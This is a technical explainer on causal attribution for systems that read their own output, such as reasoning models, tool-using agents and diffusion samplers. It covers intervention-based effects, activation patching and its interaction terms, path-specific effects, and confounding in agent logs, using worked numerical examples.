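# Attributing behavior to causes in multi-step computation: reasoning traces, agents and diffusion sampling

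## Computations that take in their own output, and what it means to find a cause

Causal attribution means finding what caused an outcome. For a neural network, the outcome is some behavior, such as a wrong answer or a deleted file, and the candidate causes are parts of the input and parts of the network. Researchers developed most attribution methods for networks that turn one input into one output in a single pass. But many current systems run the same network dozens or thousands of times, and each run takes in what earlier runs produced. These systems include language models that reason in text before they answer, agents that call tools and read the results, and diffusion models that make an image by removing noise a little at a time.

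When a system takes in its own output, an investigator wants to know which round went wrong, and perhaps which part of the network was involved, but changing an early round also changes the input to every later round. Statisticians have studied this structure in medicine since the 1980s, because doctors treating a chronic illness adjust the treatment at each visit according to how the patient responded to the last one. Much of the theory that AI researchers now need comes from that work.

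### Three processes

A step is one round of a repeated computation. A trajectory is the full record of one run, and the history of a step is everything in the trajectory before that step.

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A sampling program draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, traced how DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, worked out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. They treated each sentence as a step, because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several reasoning steps. Counting from 0, sentence 8 multiplies five digits by four bits each and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and the zero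 that would pad it to four bits does not count. Sentence 12 suggests there may be a leading zero, and sentence 13 proposes converting the number to decimal first. The next twenty sentences arrive at 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and sentence 41 gives the correct answer, 19. Sentence 42 mentions the earlier answer of 20, and a long recheck follows. The model could write sentence 42 only because sentence 8 was by then part of its input.

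An agent adds the outside world to this loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary program that builds the prompts, runs the tools and calls the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one run of OpenAI's coding agent, in which the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model produces some reasoning and a request to run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the printed text to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. Each new prompt begins with the previous one, unchanged.

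Two things complicate the search for causes. The agent's actions change files on the machine, so part of the history is stored outside the prompt. When a conversation exceeds a set length, Codex also replaces it with a shorter list of items, so the model does not always read the whole history.

Diffusion models start from an array of pure noise. In training, the network sees clean images with noise mixed in and learns to predict the noise. In generation it predicts the noise in the current array, and the sampler subtracts a portion of that prediction and repeats. Ho, Jain and Abbeel, in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), gave the method its standard form, known as DDPM. With the symbols that Fleuret (2025), in *Denoising Diffusion*, uses for it, one update is

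xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε(xₜ, t)) + σₜ z

Here xₜ is the current array, ε is the network's prediction of the noise in it, and z is a fresh random draw. The fixed numbers βₜ set the amount of noise at each stage, with αₜ = 1 − βₜ, ᾱₜ the product of the α's up to t, and σₜ = √βₜ. The index t counts down, from 1,000 to 0 in the original setup.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 to produce an image in 50 steps from the prompt "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background". At the first step, the model's running estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognizable, but they could already predict from the network's internal activity roughly where the men and the trees would stand.

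### Unrolling the loop

A diagram of any of these processes contains a cycle, because the model writes to the text and the text feeds back into the model. The cycle disappears once every step gets its own node. Sentence 13 influences only the sentences after it, so all arrows point forward in time. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) treats a model that extends a prompt of k tokens to a total length of n as one large circuit made of n − k copies of the original network. The reasoning traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 4,208 tokens, so the circuit for a trace of average length would contain about 4,200 copies.

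The model uses the same weights at every step, so each component, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones), recurs at every step. The claim that a certain head caused an error is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to the head at one step or at every step. Testing these two possibilities requires different experiments.

The three graphs also differ in which steps their arrows connect. In text generation, each token depends on all the text before it, so arrows run from every step to every later one. A diffusion update depends only on the current array, the prompt and the step number. Its graph is therefore a chain, and an early step can affect the image only through the array it outputs. In an agent's graph, some arrows run outside the text, as when one command edits a file and another reads it ten steps later.

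Randomness also enters at different points. Bogdan and colleagues sampled with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, so a value below 1 favors the more likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95 and excludes the rest. The resulting rule, which maps a history to a distribution over next steps, is the model's policy.

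An agent's randomness comes from both its model and its tools, since a web page or a server may respond differently on a second visit. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the model's randomness. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that hosted models still vary from call to call, because rounding depends on the order of additions and on how many requests the server handles together. A local model that served one request at a time with a fixed seed repeated its output exactly. The diffusion sampler DDPM adds noise at the start and again at each update. A popular variant, DDIM, leaves out the later noise. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) notes that the starting array then uniquely determines the image.

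### Cause as the result of an intervention

A structural causal model turns such a graph into equations. Each variable gets a rule that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term of its own. For a trajectory with input x, steps S₁ to S_T and outcome Y, the rules are

Sₜ = fₜ(S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁, x, εₜ) and Y = g(S₁, …, S_T, x, ε_Y)

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a model of this form for systems whose reasoning steps are internal vectors instead of sentences. The model fits written reasoning equally well.

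An intervention, written do(Sₜ = s), replaces the rule for Sₜ with the constant s and leaves all other rules unchanged. Later steps are still computed from their history, which now contains s, so intervening on a real system requires setting the step and running the rest again. Selecting the recorded runs in which Sₜ happened to equal s is a different operation. Whatever led the model to produce s in those runs may also have affected the outcome independently of s, so logs can give a misleading picture of the effect of s. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) states that an action counts as an intervention only if whatever sets the variable is independent of the variable's usual causes and of its noise. An experimenter's coin flip meets this condition, but a model's decision to run tests because it has just read an error message does not.

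The potential outcome Y(s) is the outcome that a given run would have had under do(Sₜ = s), with every other noise term as it was. The effect of s rather than s′ on that run is Y(s) − Y(s′). Nobody can observe both terms in an ordinary run, since the step took one value only. What an experimenter can estimate is the average effect,

E[Y | do(Sₜ = s)] − E[Y | do(Sₜ = s′)]

by running the process many times under each setting and subtracting the averages. For an outcome that is either success or failure, this is a difference between two success rates.

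The base-16 problem shows how much a single run can differ from the average. Bogdan and colleagues print five other sentences that the model produced when it resampled sentence 13 with sentences 0 to 12 unchanged. Two of them, one of which also proposed going through decimal, led to the correct answer. The other three, including one that began by writing the first digit as 0110, led to a wrong answer. Each result comes from a single continuation and depends partly on chance, so estimating a sentence's success rate requires continuing from it many times.

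A step is only one of the things that an experimenter can set. Shah writes an agent's trajectory as [s₀, (a₁, o₁), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y], in which s₀ is the starting state, each a is an action, each o is the result that the tool returned, and y scores the outcome between 0 and 1. Five operations apply to it:

- draw an action again from the same policy
- force a particular action
- replace a tool's result
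- edit the history
- swap the model from some step onward

After any of these five changes to a step, the agent makes all its later decisions again. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) adopts all five but rejects a sixth option, deleting the step. The system would never encounter a trajectory with a missing step in use, so its reaction to one is poor evidence about its ordinary behavior. Researchers can also hold some later steps fixed instead of letting them all respond, but this measures a different kind of effect.

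### Activation patching, and where it stops

Researchers have applied this idea within a single pass for years, calling it activation patching. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure using a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers first run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum sentence, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones. If this shifts the output toward "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. They repeat the test for every component in the network.

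Patching in the other direction, from a clean run into a corrupted one, tests whether a component is enough to restore the right answer. Van Duijn and colleagues give the usual score, in which each P is the probability of the right answer:

effect = (P(patched) − P(corrupted)) / (P(clean) − P(corrupted))

Suppose "Rome" has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 after the patch. The score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Breaking a component and restoring it can give different results. If the answer needs two components, breaking either one ruins it, but restoring only one has no effect. If either component is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, but breaking only one has no effect.

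In the terms used above, a patch is do(...) applied to an activation, on a graph whose steps are the network's layers. This case is unusually easy because the forward pass is deterministic (rounding aside) until the sampler draws a token. An investigator can therefore compute the result with and without the patch for the same input, without averaging over noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn, however, that the findings hold only for the kind of prompts tested.

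That warning becomes serious for a model that reads its own output, because the model keeps producing new prompts for itself. Suppose patching had located the heads responsible for the "20" in sentence 8 of the base-16 run. The map could be entirely accurate for that token without explaining why the run ended at 19. The ending depended on sentence 13 and the arithmetic after it, which had not been written when the mapped pass took place. A patch in one pass shifts the probabilities of one token. It changes the text only if the sampler then draws a different token, and every later pass then works on the changed text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) makes the related point that any method for explaining a classifier can explain one generated token, but an explanation that goes straight from the prompt to the answer loses the causal structure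 of the text in between. One can patch a pass and then let the model continue writing, but that is an experiment on the trajectory, and sampling reintroduces chance at the next token.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, ran into these limits with a web agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step the agent had to choose from a list of actions available on the page, and 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. Patching gave some information within a single step. After the researchers corrupted the list with noise, restoring the clean state at layer 27 raised the probability of the agent's chosen word by up to 0.36. But in half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element earlier in the run. In those steps, corrupting the list did not change the choice, since the model could recover the element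 from the record of its own past actions. Patching holds that record fixed, although the same model wrote it a few steps before.

Comparing runs across steps worked less well. To get a matched pair of runs, one valid and one invalid, the researchers deleted the agent's chosen action from the list. Only 38% of these deletions led the agent to invent an action, and after one more step the two runs differed too much to compare. Patching needs a baseline that differs in only one respect, and an agent's runs soon differ in many. The study covered one small model and one kind of failure, but the runs diverged because the context and web page change with every action, which is common to agents.

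### An agent that makes two decisions

The following example is small enough to work out by hand, and its probabilities are invented. A coding agent first either reads the documentation (A₁ = 1) or skips it (A₁ = 0). An error message then appears (L = 1) or does not (L = 0). Next, the agent either runs the tests (A₂ = 1) or skips them (A₂ = 0), and the task succeeds (Y = 1) or fails (Y = 0).

| Variable | Situation | Chance that it equals 1 |
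|---|---|---|
| A₁: reads the documentation | start of the run | 0.5 |
| L: error message appears | after reading | 0.2 |
| L: error message appears | without reading | 0.6 |
| A₂: runs the tests | error seen | 0.8 |
| A₂: runs the tests | no error seen | 0.2 |
| Y: task succeeds | no error, no tests | 0.8 |
| Y: task succeeds | no error, tests | 0.9 |
| Y: task succeeds | error, no tests | 0.2 |
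| Y: task succeeds | error, tests | 0.5 |

The rows for A₁ and A₂ are the agent's policy, and the rows for L and Y describe its environment. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, a run in which the agent reads the documentation, sees no error, skips the tests and succeeds has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256. The table becomes a structural causal model if each variable gets its own random number between 0 and 1 and equals 1 when that number is below the listed probability. The intervention do(A₂ = 1) removes the two rows for A₂, so the tests always run, and leaves the other seven rows unchanged.

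Reading the documentation has no direct arrow to the tests or to success, and any effect it has on the task goes through the error message. The message has two outgoing arrows, one to the agent's second decision and one directly to the outcome.

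## What "this step caused the outcome" can mean

Whether reading the documentation helps the two-decision agent depends on what happens to the rest of the run when the first decision changes. The total effect includes all the later changes that result. The agent tests by its usual rule, which gives a success rate of 0.82 in runs without an error and 0.44 in runs with one. If the experimenter forces the agent to read, errors appear in 20% of runs and the overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.744. If the experimenter forbids reading, errors appear in 60% of runs and the rate is 0.4 × 0.82 + 0.6 × 0.44 = 0.592. The total effect of reading is the difference, 0.152.

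A controlled direct effect compares outcomes with and without a step while holding chosen later variables at fixed values. If the harness always runs the tests, reading raises the success rate from 0.66 to 0.82, an effect of 0.16. If the harness never runs them, reading raises the rate from 0.44 to 0.68, an effect of 0.24. If the experimenter holds constant both the error message and whether the tests run, reading has no effect, because it affects the outcome only through those two variables.

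The total effect of reading the documentation is 0.152, which is smaller than the effect with testing held fixed, whether the agent always tests or never does. An agent that skips the documentation meets more errors and so tests more often (in 56% of runs, against 32% after reading), which recovers part of what it lost. The total effect is the relevant figure for deciding whether to tell this agent to read, unless the tests are about to become compulsory, in which case it is 0.16, the effect when the agent always tests.

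*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that a step can have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, solely by changing the decision made at a later step. Conversely, each step in a chain can depend on the one before it even though the first step has no total effect on the outcome. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, an agent may introduce a bug, see a test fail and repair the bug. Someone who traced the successful outcome back one step at a time would reach the bug and might wrongly count it as a cause of the success.

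### Effects along one path

Holding the tests always on or always off is artificial, since this agent does neither. A natural effect instead holds a mediator (a variable through which an earlier cause acts) at the value it would have taken in the same run under the other treatment. Write A₂(0) for the testing decision the agent would make without reading, and A₂(1) for the one it would make after reading. With testing as the mediator, the two natural effects of reading are

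direct: E[Y(1, A₂(0))] − E[Y(0, A₂(0))]

indirect: E[Y(0, A₂(1))] − E[Y(0, A₂(0))]

The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when reading stays off and only the testing decision changes, to what it would have been after reading. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) explains that this effect has no controlled counterpart because it is unclear what values the other variables should be fixed at.

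A path-specific effect generalizes both. The investigator chooses which arrows transmit the change, and the others carry their baseline values. In the agent example, the indirect effect through testing follows the path from reading to the message, to the tests, to success, while the direct arrow from the message to success carries the value it would have had without reading. This effect can be used to test whether reading makes the agent less careful because it doesn't see an error.

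Computing it requires knowing which message the same run would produce without reading and which it would produce after reading. The probabilities given so far do not determine this. A single random number between 0 and 1 might determine the message in both cases, so that an error appears without reading if the number is below 0.6 and after reading if it is below 0.2. Or each case might draw a separate number.

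| Message without reading | Message after reading | Chance, one shared number | Chance, separate numbers | Success rate if the environment keeps the first message and the agent sees the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| error | error | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| error | none | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| none | error | 0 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| none | none | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.82 |

Averaging the last column gives 0.520 with a shared number and 0.510 with separate ones. Subtracting the baseline of 0.592 gives effects of −0.072 and −0.082. Reading does make the agent somewhat less careful, but nobody can find the exact size of this effect by setting variables and running the process. The chance of an error is 0.6 without reading and 0.2 after it under both assumptions, so every such experiment gives the same results, and no ordinary run shows both messages.

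### The recanting witness

Avin and colleagues proved exactly when this happens. They call a variable like the error message a recanting witness because it takes the value it would have if the agent had read the documentation along one arrow, and the value it would have if the agent had not along another. In general, suppose an investigator allows some paths from X to Y and blocks others. A variable W is a recanting witness if an allowed path leads from X to W, and both an allowed path and a blocked path lead from W to Y. If there is such a variable, even the results of every possible experiment on the system do not determine the effect. They do determine it if there is no such variable and the noise terms of the variables are independent.

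Their medical example has the same structure as the coding agent. AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS, can cause pneumonia and severe headaches, which doctors treat with antibiotics and painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so experiments cannot isolate the part of AZT's effect on survival that goes through the antibiotics. They can isolate the part that goes through the painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

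To prove the negative result, Avin and colleagues built two models that give the same results in every experiment. In both, a variable R depends on Z and on a hidden draw with three equally likely results, and R equals 1 with probability 2/3 when Z is 0 and 1/3 when Z is 1. Switching Z changes R for every hidden draw in one model, but for only one of the three draws in the other. They added an outcome that R affects by two routes, and switched Z along only one of them. The outcome occurred with probability 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other.

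One undetermined quantity can affect several paths. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a treatment with two successive mediators, which gives four paths to the outcome. Measuring all four takes five averages, each with one more path switched to baseline than the last. The data determine only four of these averages, and the fifth is needed to calculate the effects of two paths. Repeated treatments create more places for a conflict, which *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) describes as two routes onward from the same intermediate variable that require different values of the same earlier treatment.

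In a reasoning trace, arrows run from each sentence to all later ones, so almost any question about a single route through the text involves a recanting witness. In diffusion sampling, the chain of arrays has only one route through it, unless the investigator also follows the arrows inside the network.

Some statisticians redefine the effect instead. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) proposes a version that remains identifiable when there is a recanting witness. It argues that merely recording an extra variable should not make an effect unknowable. The new quantity is useful if it answers the investigator's question, but it no longer describes what each run would have done under both treatments.

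### Showing the agent one message while the environment keeps another

In a software experiment, the harness can alter a tool's result before the model reads it, so that the agent reads that everything worked while the environment contains an error. An epidemiologist cannot do the equivalent, which would be to give a patient pneumonia and have the doctor prescribe as if the patient's lungs were clear. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) uses the term edge intervention for giving a variable different values along different outgoing arrows in a causal graph.

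With this technique, the experimenter can measure the last column of the table directly. Hiding a real error lowers the success rate from 0.44 to 0.26. Reporting an error that does not exist raises it from 0.82 to 0.88, because the false report prompts the agent to run the tests. The experimenter still does not know how often each pair of messages belongs to the same run. The error probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 restrict the path effect to between −0.096, if no run would produce an error both with and without reading, and −0.072, if every run with an error after reading would also have had one without reading.

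If the tool is a program with repeatable random numbers, the experimenter can find the pairs by running it both ways. With a live web server, the experimenter has to assume them. The experimenter could also leave reading off and show the agent a message drawn at random from those that follow reading, regardless of what the environment contains. This gives −0.082 under both assumptions about the random numbers. It measures the effect of a deliberate mismatch, which may be enough for a team deciding how prominently to display errors.

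The split must also hold for the rest of the run. If the agent's next command prints the true state of the files, the blocked arrow is open again. Information can easily arrive by a second route, as it did when Aghzal and colleagues' web agent recovered page elements from the record of its own past actions. The altered message must also be one the agent could plausibly have received in ordinary use.

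*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) applies the idea to models that answer questions about an image and can call a tool to zoom in on part of it. A zoom could improve the answer because the enlarged crop contains useful detail. The call itself could also change the answer, for instance by making the model more confident in its first guess. To separate the two effects, the experimenters keep the call but replace the real crop with a counterfactual one. They subtract the change in performance with the counterfactual crop from the change with the real crop, and treat the difference as a local estimate of the natural indirect effect through the crop. The estimate depends on the substitute, since a crop of the wrong region might mislead the model, while a blank one would only fail to help.

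### Changing a component at one step or at every step

The effect of disabling a component depends on when it is disabled and for how long. Suppose the coding agent has a component that inclines it to take precautions, and disabling that component makes the agent skip the precaution it is considering. With the component active, the agent succeeds in 0.668 of runs. Disabling it at the first decision removes the reading and lowers the rate to 0.592, a loss of 0.076. Disabling it only at the second decision removes the tests and lowers the rate to 0.56, a loss of 0.108. Disabling it at both lowers the rate to 0.44.

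That loss of 0.228 is larger than the sum of the separate losses, 0.184. An agent that skips the documentation runs into more errors, and tests help most when there is an error, so losing the tests as well does more damage. Measuring the component's effect one step at a time and adding the results would therefore understate its importance to the whole run. Dividing the extra 0.044 between the two steps requires an additional rule, such as Shapley values.

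In patching experiments, this choice is an implementation detail. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patches clean activations into a corrupted run, then lets the model write up to 4,096 tokens. It applies the patch only while the model processes the prompt. The patching code runs on every pass, so it would otherwise insert the prompt's activations at each new token and contaminate the rest of the text. The experiment measures the total effect of changing the component once, at the start.

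*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) varies the number of generation steps patched between two runs from the same prompt, one correct and one hallucinated. In one series, the experimenters patch a single step, trying steps 0 to 4 in turn. In another, they patch step 1 alone, then steps 1 and 2, and so on up to steps 1 to 4. After each intervention, the model generates the rest of the output without further patching.

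When several models interact, the later steps also include other models' decisions. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that changing one output score without regenerating the later play can miss the effect on the group. Its experiments therefore also remove a direction from a model's activations during the game, so that later moves respond to the altered ones.

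An intervention at every step also needs a rule for what to insert. Once the texts of two runs differ, an activation saved from the tenth token of one has no natural counterpart at the tenth token of the other. Removing a fixed direction can be done at any token, but it doesn't test the same thing as copying in activations that the model produced elsewhere.

### What an attribution score holds fixed

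Feature attribution methods give each input token a score for its contribution to an output. In a model that reads its own text, those scores depend on the same kind of choice. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that researchers state five things along with any set of scores:

- the quantity they are explaining, such as a token's probability or its logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability)
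- what they hold fixed
- which output they are explaining
- the process that generated it
- which features are eligible to receive credit

Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." If the model's own earlier words can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est". If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to conclude that the prompt did not matter because the generated words received most of the credit. An engineer investigating an invented fact in a summary could make this mistake and start adjusting how the model samples its text, when the problem was a passage in the source document.

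To measure the size of the problem, Nguyen ran OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, on 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset, with answers of up to 16 tokens. Nguyen scored the tokens with Integrated Gradients, which moves the input in a straight line from an all-zero baseline to its real value and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total credit, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens the remaining 36%. Most of the formatting credit went to a start-of-text marker that carries no content.

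Nguyen then held the generated words fixed and gave credit only to the prompt. This removed the 29% and also reordered the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and only a little over half of the top five tokens stayed the same. Explaining the token's log-probability instead of its logit also reordered the prompt tokens, with a correlation of 0.57. These results cover one attribution method and short answers, and the 29% could be quite different for a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens.

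Holding the generated words fixed also has a drawback, because it gives the counterpart of a controlled direct effect. Suppose a misleading passage in the document caused the model to write a wrong name, and the invented fact two sentences later followed from that name. With the name held fixed, the passage may receive almost no credit for the fact, just as reading had no effect once the experimenter fixed the message and the tests. Nguyen notes that such scores add up to the prompt's contribution given the earlier words, not to the model's total behavior.

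Another of Nguyen's settings scores the probability of the whole generated text given the prompt. This covers influence that passes through earlier words, but only influence on the probability of producing that exact text. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, so measuring the prompt's effect on correctness requires changing the prompt and generating again, which Nguyen treats as a separate question.

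### The interaction inside a patching result

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two directions of activation patching measure different effects. Let a be the clean input, a′ the corrupted input, M the patched component and Y the output score. Restoring the component in a corrupted run measures Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), which they call the pure indirect effect. Corrupting it in a clean run measures Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), for which they use the name natural indirect effect. (The indirect effect defined earlier for the coding agent is of the pure kind.) The natural effect equals the pure effect plus an interaction:

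INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

The coding agent example also has an interaction. If a is reading, a′ is not reading and M is testing, with one shared random number for the message, the four terms are 0.744, 0.520, 0.768 and 0.592, so the interaction is 0.048. The effect through testing is −0.072 if the rest of the run is as it would be without reading, and −0.024 if it is as it would be after reading. The effects differ because reading removes the error in 40% of runs and makes the agent less likely to test in those runs, and skipping a test matters more when the error is still there.

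In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so information can always bypass the patched component, and later layers combine that information nonlinearly with the component's output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues connect this to the recanting witness. The difficulty is milder here than in Avin and colleagues' theorem because a forward pass has no hidden random draws and a researcher can compute all four terms. The results also count against the claim in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that direct and indirect contributions cannot be told apart within a single pass. Later layers' outputs depend on those of earlier layers, even though the later layers involve no new decision.

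Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on a well-studied task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They used 1,000 pairs of prompts, in which the corrupted prompt had new names and repeated none of them. The output score was the difference in logits between the right and the wrong name. One head that copies the right name to the output had the largest pure effect, 2.575. Its interaction was −2.281, so its natural effect was 0.294, which ranked only 12th. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by pure effect but between 15th and 128th by natural effect. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15.

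Mueller warned in 2024 that patching one component at a time misses redundant causes, and recommended both removing and injecting activations. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined several ways of avoiding the interaction, and each failed in at least one case.

Ranking heads by pure effect finds the backup heads but misses heads that matter only when other heads are working. Nine heads help detect that a name occurs twice. Ranking by natural effect puts all nine in the top 26, the size of the known circuit for the task, while ranking by pure effect puts only one there. That head has a natural effect of 1.082 and a pure effect of 0.020.

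More similar prompts make the interaction smaller. Its size is at most the product of three factors: how much the component's output changes, how much the information bypassing the component changes, and how sharply the later computation curves. Corrupting the prompt only by swapping the two names raised the correlation between the rankings from 0.509 to 0.919. But both versions of the prompt then contain a repeated name, so the test no longer exposes the heads that detect the repetition. Four of those heads drop out of the top 26 under the natural effect as well.

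The effect of patching a group of heads includes interactions between them. Disabling the circuit's 26 heads lowered the output score by 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but shift it 1.08 toward the wrong name when the circuit is disabled.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure and report the interaction, since it shows when a component's importance depends on the rest of the model. Only a search over combinations of components is sure to account for all of the interaction, and such a search is already infeasible for a single pass of a large model. A reasoning trace adds more combinations, because an attention head at one token can interact with the same head thousands of tokens later.

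## Feedback between steps and state: why logs mislead, and the g-formula

The effects defined so far compare what would happen under different interventions, but an investigator often has only a record of what did happen. *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (Robins, 1986) addresses this problem in records of industrial workers. Sick employees tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure to the chemicals they handled. The people with the highest total exposure are therefore those who stayed healthy enough to keep working, which makes the exposure look safer than it is.

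Comparing only people with the same employment status does not solve the problem. If the chemical made some workers ill and the illness made them leave their jobs, leaving reflects part of the harm, and the comparison hides that part. Robins observed that standard methods could underestimate the harm whether or not they adjusted for employment status. In a new analysis of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, he found that arsenic increased deaths from lung cancer and from all causes, which standard methods had failed to detect.

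Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, call this structure treatment-confounder feedback. A confounder is a variable that influences both a treatment and the outcome, and there is feedback when earlier treatments also influence the confounder. The coding agent's error message fits this description. It makes the agent more likely to run the tests and the task less likely to succeed, and the agent's earlier decision to read the documentation makes the message less likely.

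### A drug that appeared to triple the death rate

*Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) studied 2,178 HIV-positive men who had not yet developed AIDS or taken antiretroviral drugs. Over a median follow-up of 69 months, 1,296 of them started taking zidovudine (AZT) and 750 died. Doctors decided when to prescribe it partly by the patient's CD4 count, which measures immune cells in the blood that HIV depletes. A low count also predicts death, and taking zidovudine changes later counts.

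The unadjusted death rate among men on zidovudine was 3.6 times the rate among men not on it. The drug went mostly to men whose immune systems were already failing, so this ratio compares sicker men with healthier ones.

Adjusting for age, blood counts and symptoms at the start of follow-up brought the ratio down to 2.3. This accounts for how the men differed at the start but not for what happened later. A man could start with a high CD4 count, decline over three years and receive the drug because of the decline. The adjustment would still match him with men who had started out like him and stayed well.

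Adding each man's latest CD4 count and other current measurements to the regression doesn't solve the problem. When Hernán and colleagues did this, the ratio fell to 0.4, but they warn that this number has no causal interpretation. Holding the current CD4 count fixed removes any effect that earlier treatment had through that count. Adjusting for current measurements can also make the drug appear to improve survival when it doesn't. Zidovudine can lower the red blood cell count, and so can a shortage of stem cells in the bone marrow, which is itself dangerous. If two men have the same low count and only one took the drug, the drug may explain the treated man's count, so his marrow is probably healthier than the other man's. He is then more likely to survive even if the drug has no effect on survival.

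To handle the feedback, Hernán and colleagues weighted each man's record by how likely his treatment history was, given his changing health. The ratio was then 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.0, so the drug appears to have lowered the death rate by about 30%. This holds only if the records include everything that influenced both the prescriptions and survival, and we cannot confirm that from the data.

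### The same mistake in an agent's logs

Suppose a team has thousands of logs from the two-decision coding agent but can't run it again. The agent succeeded in 60.9% of the runs where it ran the tests and in 71.4% of the runs where it skipped them. Judging by these rates, testing lowers the chance of success by about 10 percentage points.

But this agent mostly tests when something has already gone wrong. An error message appeared in 73% of the runs with tests and only 14% of the runs without them. Errors appeared in 40% of all runs, so the success rate would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74 if the harness always ran the tests, and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56 if it never ran them. Testing therefore raises the success rate by 0.18.

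Logs of real coding agents show a similar pattern. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined six models working on 500 reported software problems. When agents wrote their own test files, they ran them an average of 6.45 times on problems they failed to solve and 4.82 times on problems they solved. Chen and colleagues state that such comparisons do not estimate the effect of testing. They also changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage writing test files. The number of problems each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. The prompts directly changed how often agents wrote test files, not how often they ran them, but the result gives no sign that testing caused the failures.

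Reasoning traces can mislead in the same way. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.252 between trace length and accuracy for Qwen3-4B, but the correlation was close to zero among traces that followed the same plan and differed only in length. The longer traces came disproportionately from the model's harder attempts, which can make longer reasoning appear to reduce accuracy.

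The bias can also make a behavior look more helpful than it is. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that agents are between 1.5 and 4 times more likely to succeed when they correct a faulty tool call or a departure from instructions partway through a run. Correcting mistakes probably helps, but an easy task makes both the correction and the success more likely, so the logs do not show how much the correction itself helps.

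### Why adjusting for the message is not enough

The team could correct its estimate of testing's effect by comparing runs with the same message. Testing raises the success rate by 0.3 after an error and by 0.1 without one. Weighting these increases by how often each situation occurs gives the true effect, 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18.

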